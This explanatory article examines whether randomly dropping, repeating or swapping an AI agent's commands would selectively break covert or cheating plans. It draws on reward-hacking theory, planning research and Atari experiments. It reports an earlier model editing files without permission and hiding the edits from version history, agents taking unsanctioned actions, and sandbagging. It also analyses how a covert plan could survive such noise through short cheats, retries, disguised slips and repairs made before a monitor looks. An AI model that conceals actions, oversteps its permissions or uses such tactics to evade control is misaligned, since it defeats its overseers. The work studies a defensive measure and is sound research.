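# Can random disturbance of an AI agent's actions break harmful long plans more than useful ones?

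## The proposal and what it assumes

Random disturbance of actions is a proposed safety measure for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own. A small program between the agent and the computer would occasionally drop one of the agent's commands, run it twice, or replace it with another. The proposal assumes that deception and cheating need an exact sequence of steps, so a few random errors would ruin them, while ordinary work would still get done despite the same errors. Nobody would have to recognise the harmful plan first. A monitor that reads an agent's commands can miss a harmful one that looks innocent, but random disturbance is as likely to alter that command as any other.

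### Agents and their plans

A language model on its own only produces text. Software turns it into an agent by passing some of that text to tools (a file editor, a web browser, a company's expense system) and feeding the results back to the model. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined agents at a developer conference as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the agent has finished the task or needs a person's input.

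In an example from the same post, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks an expense category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it doesn't know the cap, ask whether to fetch the expense policy, and continue with what it learns. The steps for a single receipt depend on one another, but the receipts are mostly independent, so a mistake on the taxi receipt doesn't affect the hotel receipt. A long-horizon plan, by contrast, reaches its goal only after many dependent steps.

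The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on how the model behaved in testing, describes an example of a covert plan. An earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep the edits out of the change history in git, the tool programmers use to record changes to their code. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding agent, and none in the final version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute has since seen agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models take unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge, as Scientific American reported in 2026.

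Anthropic was fairly confident that its model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. This complicates the proposal a little because the harmful steps were part of a useful task, so a random disturbance that disrupted the concealment might have disrupted the task too.

Forbidden shortcuts of this kind are close to reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that there are limits to how well better scoring rules can prevent it. A stand-in score is unhackable, in the paper's terms, if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the designers want. Across all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, two scores can meet that condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant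 score cannot guide an agent. The theorem does not show that hacking is common, but it is a reason to look for safeguards that work after training, when the agent is already acting.

### Where the randomness enters

Action noise changes an agent's action at random, after the agent has chosen the action and before it takes effect. The idea has a precise form in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, distinguish two versions. In one, something else takes over with probability α, so that the behaviour that reaches the world is the mixture

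(1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in situation s, and π̄(a | s) is the same probability for whatever interferes. In the other version every action shifts a little: the agent chooses a, and the world receives (1 − α)a + αā. They liken the takeover to a sudden push on a robot and the shift to a constant force. Their interference comes from an adversary that picks the worst action available. The safety proposal would draw the interference at random, which is milder.

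Only the takeover transfers easily to language-model agents. A robot's action is a number, such as the torque on a joint, and a slightly different torque produces a slightly different movement. A language-model agent's command is text, and changing one character in a file name will usually produce an error message, or occasionally a valid command that does something else entirely. Noise for such an agent therefore means dropping, repeating or swapping whole commands, or changing one of their settings. For example, the hotel bill might be filed under "meals", or the step that keeps a forbidden edit out of the change history might never run. The operator would also have to decide whether to tell the agent which command actually ran. This choice matters a lot because an agent that knows about a slip can try to repair it.

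A disturbed action can also do damage of its own. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that such an action "may be unreasonable and cause safety risks". In an accident described in the Mythos system card, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation job, and it took down every user's similar jobs. No random disturbance was involved, but a random change to one setting in a stop command could plausibly have the same effect.

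Randomness can enter an agent's work in other places, and much of the available evidence comes from these.

The disturbance can enter through the tool's reply, so that the command runs as written but the agent receives a wrong or incomplete answer, or a false error. This is a form of fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors into a running system to see how it copes. *Noisy environment regulate utility maximizers*, a theoretical post from a research programme on AI safety, treats noisy observations and noisy actions as mostly equivalent. They differ for an agent that can look again, because action noise changes the world in a way the agent can then discover, whereas a false reply misleads the agent about a command that had its intended effect.

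Randomness can enter when a language model generates text. The model gives each possible next word a probability and draws from these, and the sampling temperature sets how random the draw is. A developer can also collect several complete answers, perhaps drawn from a base distribution (a reference pattern of behaviour, such as that of a trusted human or model), and choose one at random. In both cases, the randomness comes before the agent has settled on an action, so the chosen action is carried out unaltered.

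Lastly, the disturbance can enter through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Random changes to the weights produce a somewhat different model at every step, rather than a slip at just one. Researchers have used such changes to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, and the suggestion to disturb a model's chess moves is part of the same inquiry.

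Of these, the proposal uses only action noise. Results from corrupted replies, random sampling or altered weights are indirect evidence about it. They can show that some behaviour is brittle, but not whether the same behaviour would break if someone disturbed the agent's commands.

### Feedback and dead ends

How much a slip matters depends first on whether the agent notices it. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions carried out without looking at the results. A closed-loop agent observes the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes open-loop behaviour as π(a_t | o_0), which depends only on the first observation, and closed-loop behaviour as π(a_t | h_t), which depends on the whole history up to that moment. Its open-loop examples include HuggingGPT, which plans a complete sequence of tasks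 from the user's first request. If the command that creates a file is dropped from such a sequence, the later commands still run, even though the file they need is missing. A closed-loop agent can see that the file is missing and issue the command again, which takes an extra step.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a language model by itself is open-loop and that the harness, the software around it, supplies the feedback that lets it correct itself. The harness is also the natural place to insert action noise. An operator could make the noise more disruptive by giving the agent less feedback, but the expense claims depend on that feedback too.

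An agent that notices a slip cannot recover if the slip has led to a dead end, a state from which the plan can no longer succeed, for example because the agent has been caught. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state s with P*(s) = 0, where P*(s) is the best possible chance of reaching the goal from s. They separate problems in which a careful agent can avoid every dead end from problems in which some risk of reaching one remains whatever the agent does.

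Action noise can make an avoidable risk unavoidable. In a planning puzzle recounted by treszkai (2018), a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, but climbing down alone carries a 40% chance of a broken neck. Without noise, calling carries no risk. If one call in ten turned at random into a climb, even the most cautious person would run a 4% risk of a broken neck on the first attempt, and no better plan would remove it.

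Kolobov and colleagues also consider how much an agent loses by reaching a dead end, which affects what noise could achieve. In one of their examples, a fan remembers a concert in another city only on the day itself. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A cheap flight with a connection might not, but the fan would lose only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice. Climbers on Everest risk their lives, so they should maximise their chance of getting up safely before considering expense. An AI agent that would lose only a modest amount by being discovered is in a similar position to the fan. Noise could make its covert plan fail more often without stopping it from trying, and an attempt can do harm before it fails.

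### Selectivity

Useful plans can also include mistakes that can't be undone, since an email can't be unsent and a deleted file may have no copy. The proposal therefore depends on selectivity, meaning how much more a given amount of randomness lowers the success of harmful plans than that of useful ones. Suppose an undisturbed agent succeeds at 90% of both its expense claims and its hidden edits. Noise that lowers the claims to 85% and the hidden edits to 20% is highly selective. If the noise lowers both to 45%, it has no selectivity, and the operator could get the same safety by using the agent half as often. A direct experiment would run one agent on matched harmful and useful tasks under the same action noise and compare the losses.

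The post on noisy environments mentioned above is the closest theoretical forerunner of the idea. It represents an action as a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and lets the environment redraw each bit at random with probability ε. Any payoff that depends on the string can be split into parts, each depending on the product of a particular set of bits. Noise multiplies a part that depends on k bits by (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 5%, a part that depends on 3 bits keeps about 86% of its size, and one that depends on 40 bits keeps about 13%. In a long string, a payoff that depends on parity (whether the number of −1s is even or odd) nearly disappears because it involves every bit at once, while a payoff that follows the majority of the bits keeps most of its size.

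If cheating resembled parity and honest work resembled majority voting, noise would be selective. But nothing in the mathematics ties harm to parity. Usually harmless tasks, such as typing a password or writing a working computer program, can depend on exact symbols too. The model also fixes the whole string before applying any noise, so it describes an open-loop plan, in which errors can't be repaired. It shows why precision is fragile but is little help in understanding an agent that checks its work. Working out how errors accumulate when a plan unfolds step by step, and what selectivity then requires, takes a separate calculation.

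### Noise in training and noise at deployment

The proposal applies to deployment, after training is over. Noise during training has a different effect, because training then rewards whatever succeeds despite the noise. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) studied whether agents retrained amid random noise resist later disturbances better. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against their interfering adversary, and the robots could then cope with sudden pushes and changes in their mass. Even when nothing disturbed them, they did better than robots trained without the adversary.

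Retraining can make an agent resistant to random disturbance only up to a limit. *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with random noise added to every action, and averaged the results over ten runs at each of the three lower noise settings.

| Size of the noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2813 | 388 |
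| 0.20 (stress test) | 1863 | 1659 |

The loss at 0.05 is within the ordinary variation between runs. At 0.10 the robot earns much less reward and falls more than twice as often, and at 0.20 the method fails. The experiment did not include a robot trained without noise and then disturbed, so the figures do not show how much the retraining helped. They do show that a useful skill can survive small disturbances but not larger ones.

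Training and deployment are hard to keep separate in practice. An operator who wants an agent to process expense claims reliably despite action noise has good reason to train it under that noise. The agent would learn habits such as checking that a command ran and keeping a fallback ready, which would help it just as much to make a hidden edit.

### The assumptions

The proposal rests on three claims about agents and their plans, any of which could be true in one setting and false in another.

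1. Harmful plans need more precision than useful ones. More of their steps have to go exactly right, and fewer substitutes will do.
2. Errors in harmful plans are harder to undo. A slip in a covert plan tends to expose it, while a slip in ordinary work tends to cost time.
3. The agent cannot compensate. It does not detect and repair the slips, and it does not switch to a plan that tolerates them.

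Noise could break harmful plans more than useful ones if harmful plans need more precision or if their mistakes are harder to undo. Either difference could be enough without the other, but an agent may be able to compensate for both. If it can retry a failed step, it has less need to get the step right the first time, so the need for precision no longer offers protection. Retrying doesn't help an agent that has already been caught. It can only prepare beforehand, by choosing a plan with fewer steps or one in which a slip looks like an honest mistake. Random noise would make that excuse easier to believe, because every agent working under it would make honest mistakes regularly.

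## How random errors add up over a long plan

One short formula combines a plan's need for precision with the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a plan has n steps and noise disturbs each step with probability ε. Many disturbances only cost time, because a closed-loop agent can repair them. A share d of them are fatal, meaning that they ruin the attempt. Each step then ends the attempt with probability εd, and the chance of getting through all n steps is

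(1 − εd)^n.

This model is illustrative, and the inputs below are invented. It assumes that disturbances are independent, so a disturbance at one step doesn't change the chance that the next step is disturbed or that a disturbance there makes the plan fail. It also leaves out the agent's own mistakes, so a success rate of 80% means that disturbances ruin 20% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

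A disturbance can make a plan fail because nobody can undo it or because the agent never notices it. For example, a row may go missing from a spreadsheet that nobody reopens before it is sent.

When εd is small, the formula is very close to e^(−εnd), so only the product of n and d matters. Noise therefore hurts the harmful plan more only when its n × d is larger than the useful plan's. For example, a 10-step plan in which every slip is fatal and a 1,000-step plan in which one slip in a hundred is fatal both have a product of 10, so at ε = 0.01 each succeeds about 90% of the time. The approximation is less accurate under heavy noise, where the plan with the larger d succeeds somewhat less often than e^(−εnd).

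### Two pairs of plans

Suppose a covert plan has 50 steps and half of all disturbances ruin it, while a useful task has 200 steps and one disturbance in a hundred ruins it. In a second hypothetical pair, a cheat takes three steps (find the file with a test's expected answers, overwrite it, run the test), and any disturbance ruins it. An honest solution to the same problem takes 60 steps, and half of all disturbances ruin it.

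| Plan | n | d | n × d | Success at ε = 0.01 | Success at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert plan | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 78% | 8% |
| Useful task | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 98% | 82% |
| Three-step cheat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 97% | 73% |
| Honest solution | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 74% | 5% |

The useful task is four times as long as the covert plan but still succeeds much more often, because so few of its slips matter. But the noise favors the cheat over the honest solution, because the cheat has only three steps, even though a slip in any of them ruins it. At ε = 0.1, the cheat is about sixteen times as likely to succeed as the honest solution, so an agent choosing between them would have more reason to cheat than it had without the noise.

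Changing the amount of noise can't make up for a bad ratio of n × d between the two plans. Under the e^(−εnd) approximation, the useful plan's success rate is the harmful plan's success rate raised to a fixed power, which is the useful plan's n × d divided by the harmful plan's. For the first pair, that power is 0.08. Reducing the covert plan's success rate to 1% would require disturbing about 18% of commands, and the useful task would still succeed about 70% of the time. For the second pair, the power is 10. Enough noise to halve the cheat's success rate would make the honest solution succeed in well under 1% of attempts.

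The good result for the first pair depends heavily on the useful task's d of 0.01. If one disturbance in eight ruined that task, both plans would have a product of 25 and the selectivity would disappear.

There is some evidence that d could be low for ordinary work. The software company Cosmic reports that in Anthropic's data on how people use agents, only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. But the agents chose those actions, and random substitutes might be riskier. The figure also leaves out errors that someone could have undone but didn't.

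Those errors seem to be common when agents fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair their errors and go on to succeed.

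One run they describe, from a simulated software company, shows that a reversible mistake can still make an agent fail its task. The agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could have changed the name back and sent the message again with a few commands.

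Wang and colleagues also use a small model to show where d comes from. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, the chance of being clean after 100 steps is about 5%. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that figure rises to about 60%. In the simpler formula, recovery lowers the share of errors that turn fatal from 1 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or one in six, and (1 − 0.03/6)^100 gives 61%. An agent that notices errors sooner therefore has a smaller d, whether its plan is useful or harmful.

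### What repairs cost

Even a recoverable error takes time to fix, and the extra steps give the noise more chances. Suppose each recoverable error costs c extra steps. If the whole run takes N steps, it contains about Nε(1 − d) recoverable errors, so N = n + Nε(1 − d)c. Solving for N gives

N = n / (1 − ε(1 − d)c).

At ε = 0.1, with three extra steps per repair, the 200-step useful task grows to about 284 steps and its success rate drops from 82% to 75%. With five extra steps per repair, it grows to nearly 400 steps and its success rate drops to 67%. The length grows increasingly fast as c rises, and at ten extra steps per repair the formula gives 20,000 steps. Once ε(1 − d)c reaches 1, each repair causes at least one more repair on average, and the task never ends.

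Repairs lengthen the useful task more than the covert plan, because almost all of the useful task's errors are recoverable and each repair adds steps. Half of the covert plan's errors end it at once, and at three steps per repair its length grows only from 50 to 59 steps. An operator who assumes that noise only slows useful work could find that the work has stopped.

Repairs can also do harm. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that sends the payment again pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. To repair safely, the agent must first check what the original command did, which makes c larger.

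### Trying again

An agent whose attempt has failed may be able to start over. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

At ε = 0.1, the covert plan succeeds about 8% of the time. Ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 55%, and thirty would raise it to 91%. This calculation applies only if the agent can try again after a failure. If the first failure leads to the agent's discovery and removal, the chance stays at about 8%.

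In intermediate cases, only some failed attempts get the agent caught. Let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and g the share of failures that lead to capture. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught, its chance of success is s / (s + (1 − s)g). For the covert plan, that chance is 14% if half of the failures lead to capture and 45% if one in ten does. Noise that makes nine attempts in ten fail is therefore weak protection unless somebody also notices the failures.

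Retries do little for the honest solution if each one starts again at step one. At least one of ten full attempts succeeds 38% of the time, while the three-step cheat succeeds within two attempts 93% of the time. But if the operator splits the 60 steps into six stages of ten and saves the finished work after each, a stage succeeds 60% of the time on the first try and 99% of the time within five. With up to five tries per stage, all six stages succeed about 94% of the time. A covert plan can use the same method, as long as a failed stage does not expose it.

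*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the retry formula. It gave 19 language-model agents five attempts at each of 467 tasks, which involved sending requests to simulated web services. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, passed 68.5% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed 99.7% of the tasks at least once and 15% all five times. In fact, no model passed more than 92.3% of the tasks at least once, and GPT-5.4 mini passed 42.2% all five times. A model's chance of success varies from task to task, so applying the formula to its average pass rate overstates how much retries help.

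Failures due to noise are different because the operator draws the noise afresh on every attempt. An agent that has a working plan but was unlucky can therefore expect the full benefit of the formula, except as limited by the state that the last attempt left behind. As Wan and colleagues point out, an agent whose requests change things in outside systems "does not get free retries".

### How independent the errors are

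The same test can be used to check the multiplication in (1 − εd)^n directly. Wan and colleagues linked tasks into chains of up to 20 and compared each chain's actual pass rate with the product of its tasks' separate pass rates, which is the rate expected if failures are independent. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates are both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate is 41.4% and the actual rate is 74.4%, excluding two families of chains in which nearly every attempt failed.

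Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only a chain's final result and the earlier steps that result depends on, so mistakes in other steps don't count. The other likely cause is that models which succeed at the early tasks in a simulated system also tend to succeed at the later ones. The test doesn't separate the two causes. Both would also help a plan under noise. Disturbing a step that the outcome doesn't depend on does no harm, which would mean a lower d in the formula.

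Research on task length has moved away from a constant rate of failure as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that such a rate, counted per minute that a human would need for the task, explained AI agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up that assumption after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

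success = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and k = 1 corresponds to a constant failure rate. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. If an agent completes half of all tasks of some length, a constant rate implies that it completes 25% of tasks twice as long. With k = 0.6 the figure is 35%.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, the chance that a long run stays free of errors falls faster than it would at a constant error rate, perhaps because agents are bad at detecting and undoing early errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, which made the models less accurate on later steps. They also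 cite an agent running on GPT-4, an older model, whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This comparison is weaker evidence, since harder problems would cause both the failed edit and the later difficulty.

Both patterns could hold at once. Hamilton's curve pools many tasks, which would flatten it if some tasks are much easier for an agent than others of the same length. The risk could still jump after a slip within a single run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the data do not confirm. It describes outcomes as split between runs that go fine and runs that fail completely.

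All of these results concern mistakes that agents make by themselves. Action noise is independent because a program draws it separately for each command, and it stays just as frequent when the agent is doing well. Its effect on the agent's later actions is less certain. At ε = 0.1, the 200-step task undergoes about 20 disturbances and the 50-step covert plan at most about five. If every recoverable disturbance also makes the agent more error-prone for a while, this extra harm falls more on the useful task, and the noise is less selective than the table suggests.

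### Replanning after a surprise

Long before language-model agents, researchers in automated planning studied what happens to plans when actions don't always work. In 2004 they held the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, for programs that choose actions with partly random outcomes. The winner ignored the probabilities. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it worked:

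1. It rewrote the problem as if every action always had its most likely outcome.
2. It asked an ordinary planner, called FF, for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal.
3. It followed the sequence until something unexpected happened, then asked FF for a new one from wherever it had ended up.

A later version instead planned as if it could choose the outcome of each action. It never entered the 2006 competition, but it did better than that year's winner in the paper's own tests. One of the 2006 problems was to collect coins in a building where a move could end in the wrong place half of the time. The program reached its goal in 93% of trials. The problem had no dead ends, so even a very high error rate did little except add steps. Those extra steps could be substantial. In a block-stacking problem, the program needed about twice as many actions as a rival that solved every case.

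Two driving problems from 2004 show the effect of dead ends more clearly. In one, a flat tyre with no spare ended the trip, and FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials. In a near copy, the driver could call a repair service at a penalty, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all 30. The program and the kind of mishap were the same in both problems, and only the chance of recovery changed, which is the property the safety proposal relies on. However, these are toy problems with small samples, and neither plan was harmful.

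The harder problem was also solvable. One of its two routes had spare tyres along it, and a competing planner completed all 30 trips.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when a program like FF-Replan loses to one that takes probabilities into account. As *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions, there must be more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choice must affect which one it takes. At some point on the way, the agent must also have two actions that might both still get it to the goal, one of which carries a higher risk of a dead end. The puzzle of the person stranded on the roof meets all of these conditions.

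Detection can give a covert plan the same structure. Suppose an agent copies a file it has no permission to read, then deletes the log entry that records the copy. If noise prevents the deletion, a monitor may read the entry and the operator may shut the agent down, leaving it unable to replan. An agent that files an expense claim under the wrong category, by contrast, is still running and can correct the mistake. An agent that only reacts to surprises would therefore do well on the claims and badly on the copying, which is the selectivity the proposal needs.

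An agent that thinks ahead is harder to stop with random errors. Little and Thiebaux's conditions describe problems in which planning ahead helps, so if a covert plan meets them, a careful agent can make the plan less likely to fail, as the rival planner did by taking the road with spare tyres. Noise would stop careful and careless agents equally only if there were a single covert route, or if every route carried the same risk of exposure.

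Noise does make some of that risk unavoidable, as in the roof puzzle. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) note in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail. For the operator, the important quantity is the covert plan's remaining chance of success when the agent takes its best route.

Detection also has to come in time. The agent can see within seconds that the deletion did not run. If nobody reads the log until the evening, the agent has time to issue the deletion again, and the missing step is as easy to repair as a misfiled receipt. If the agent could fix all but one in 25 of its slips before anyone looked, the 50-step covert plan would have a d of 0.04 and a product of 2, the same as the useful task, and noise would no longer harm the covert plan more. A slip discovered only after the plan has reached its goal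 does not lower the plan's chance of success.

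## Noise against exploits in video games and robot simulators

The planning competitions showed how one program performed on problems with and without dead ends. Atari games provide a comparison closer to the safety proposal, because researchers have tested a brittle player and more adaptable ones under the same action noise. Some of the games also contain bugs that programs have exploited for points, and at least one program did so while noise was disturbing its actions.

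### A player that memorises button presses

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program sees the screen and chooses a joystick direction and whether to press the button. Its reward is usually the change in the score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the console had no source of randomness, and early versions of the software added none. Each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. A program could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions, which is called an open-loop plan.

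Some of the paper's authors had built a program called the Brute that works this way. It stores the games it has played as a tree. Each node is a complete history of actions and screens up to some moment, and each branch is an action the program tried next. Because the game never varies, trying an action once shows exactly what it leads to. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the most valuable action at each node. It then replays the best game it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better game.

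This crude method beat the best learning program of its time on 45 of 55 games, according to an earlier test that Machado and colleagues cite. The Brute broke no game's rules, but it fits the definition of reward hacking. The benchmark's designers wanted programs that could respond to whatever happened on the screen, and the Brute earned high scores without that ability.

### Sticky actions

To tell memorising apart from skill, Machado and colleagues added action noise. At every frame, which lasts a sixtieth of a second, the game either carries out the action a that the program has just chosen or repeats the action from the frame before:

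A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, and A_t = A_(t−1) with probability ς.

They call these sticky actions and set ς to 0.25. This is equivalent to setting α to 0.25 in the takeover formula from Tessler and colleagues' robot experiments, with the previous action always used as the interfering action.

Sticky actions make a player slightly late much more often than they make it do the wrong thing. At a rate of 25%, the old action has a one-in-four chance of repeating at each frame, so the average delay is only a third of a frame. Many programs choose a new action once every four frames, and the chance that the old action lasts for all four is 0.25^4, or about 0.4%.

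Replaying a recorded game exactly is much harder. Each switch from one action to another has a 75% chance of happening on time, so a recording with 20 switches has a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned. A late switch can also produce a screen that the Brute has not recorded at that point in the game, in which case its tree contains no information for choosing the next action.

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute and two learning programs, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on five games. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen how valuable each action is. Sarsa(λ) learns the same kind of values with a simpler formula, using screen features that researchers designed by hand. The table gives each program's average score without and with sticky actions, and the change.

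| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 (−96%) | 4,173 → 3,411 (−18%) | 3,501 → 3,123 (−11%) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 (−62%) | 2,098 → 1,851 (−12%) | 4,687 → 4,552 (−3%) |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 (−100%) | 32.1 → 31.8 (−1%) | 32.2 → 31.6 (−2%) |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 (−87%) | 1,340 → 1,204 (−10%) | 1,397 → 1,431 (+2%) |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 (−90%) | 723 → 583 (−19%) | 673 → 687 (+2%) |

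Averaged over the five games, the Brute lost 87% of its score with noise, Sarsa(λ) lost 12% and DQN lost 2%, a selectivity that few other results show. DQN's changes are no larger than the ordinary variation between its runs. The Brute had the highest score in two of the games without noise, but the lowest in all five with it.

However, the experiment differs from the safety proposal in that all three programs learned under the noise, and their scores come from the last 100 games of a learning period of 50 million frames, or more than nine days of continuous play. Machado and colleagues also adapted the Brute to estimate how often an action led to each outcome. The table therefore shows how well each method learns in a noisy game. A DQN that had trained without noise might lose more than 2% of its score when an operator switched the noise on.

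The other, more important difference is that the noise separated an open-loop player from two closed-loop players, not harmful behaviour from useful behaviour. A program that watched the screen while exploiting a bug could have kept most of its score, as DQN did. Language-model agents are normally closed-loop too, whether they are filing an expense claim or hiding an edit.

### The kind of noise

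An older experiment came closer to disturbing a finished plan. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, studied neural networks that had evolved to play 61 Atari games. One set of networks had memorised its games, while the other had trained with some randomness. A random action at one frame in 200, or about every three seconds at 60 frames a second, was enough to derail the memorising networks. The other networks tolerated noise better but scored lower than the memorising ones without it.

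Hausknecht and Stone also found that the kind of noise affects selectivity. Sticky actions, which repeat the previous action, hurt the memorising networks as much as random actions did. They had very little effect on the networks that had trained with randomness, which random actions damaged more. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid and cost a life. With sticky actions, a player can let go of the joystick before the character lands, so the earlier move is unlikely to last long enough to push it off, but no such precaution works against a random jump.

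Repeating an action is a mild disturbance in these games because holding a joystick for an extra sixtieth of a second changes little. A language-model agent can also read a file twice without harm, but repeating a payment spends the money again. An operator who wanted an equally mild disturbance for such an agent would probably need a different one for each type of command, and would have to work out in advance which errors are harmless.

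Noise that acts only at the start of a task can leave exploits intact, because a precise plan can then run undisturbed for the rest of the task. Many researchers begin each game with a random number of idle frames, so that the program starts from a slightly different position every time. After that, the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that a program can still exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

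Useful players can also lose more from sticky actions than DQN did in the table. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced research software, compared DQN with a later program called Rainbow. Sticky actions typically lowered both programs' scores, although Rainbow's score rose in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without the noise, which is what researchers need from a benchmark, but an operator who wants work done would also care about the lost points.

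### Memorise first, then retrain

A program can also memorise a solution and learn to tolerate noise afterwards. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in dangerous rooms. Learning programs had done badly at it because getting from one reward to the next can take hundreds of precise actions. Such programs usually explore by sometimes acting at random, and the longer and more exact the route to a distant room, the more often a random action stops them from reaching it again.

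Go-Explore first searches the game without noise, in a repeating cycle:

1. It picks a place that it has already reached from an archive. To decide what counts as a place, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey grid and treats screens with the same grid as one place.
2. It returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game, with no random actions on the way.
3. From there it explores with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
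4. It adds any new place to the archive, together with the sequence of actions that led there. If it has reached a known place with a higher score, or in fewer steps, it replaces the old sequence.

The search uses no neural network and produces an open-loop plan. Even a few idle frames at the start would make the plan fail, because the hazards would no longer be in the positions the plan was made for.

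The second phase trains a neural network to match the memorised path's score under noise. The network starts near the end of the path and trains until it scores at least as much as the path did from there. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the network starts from the beginning of the game. Throughout, the game has sticky actions and a random number of idle frames at the start. The network is rewarded for points, not for copying the path, so it can find a better route.

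In the version that knew nothing specific about the game, the searches averaged 57,439 points without noise. The retrained networks averaged 43,763 points under noise, which is 24% less but still above the 34,900 of human experts. The networks completed the first level in 99.8% of their games. Making the precise behaviour robust through retraining took an average of 4.35 billion frames, more than three times the 1.2 billion that a search took.

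The 24% does not measure the loss caused by the noise, because the searches had also found a bug. The last room of each level is full of treasure, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. One sequence of actions lets the player stay there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of 100 searches, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring path used the bug.

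Ecoffet and colleagues removed these paths before retraining. A player who uses the bug can never leave the level, so they discarded every path that had not reached the highest level in its archive. The average before retraining therefore includes points from the bug that are absent from the paths the networks learned from. However, the networks learned only from searches that had completed the first level, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

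The experiment did not test whether the bug would still have worked under the noise, because none of the networks trained on a path that used it. It might have, since only the trigger needs an exact sequence. Once the trigger has worked, the player can collect gems for as long as the game lasts, and a late button press makes little difference. In this respect the bug resembles the three-step cheat in the earlier calculation.

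### What retraining adds and where it fails

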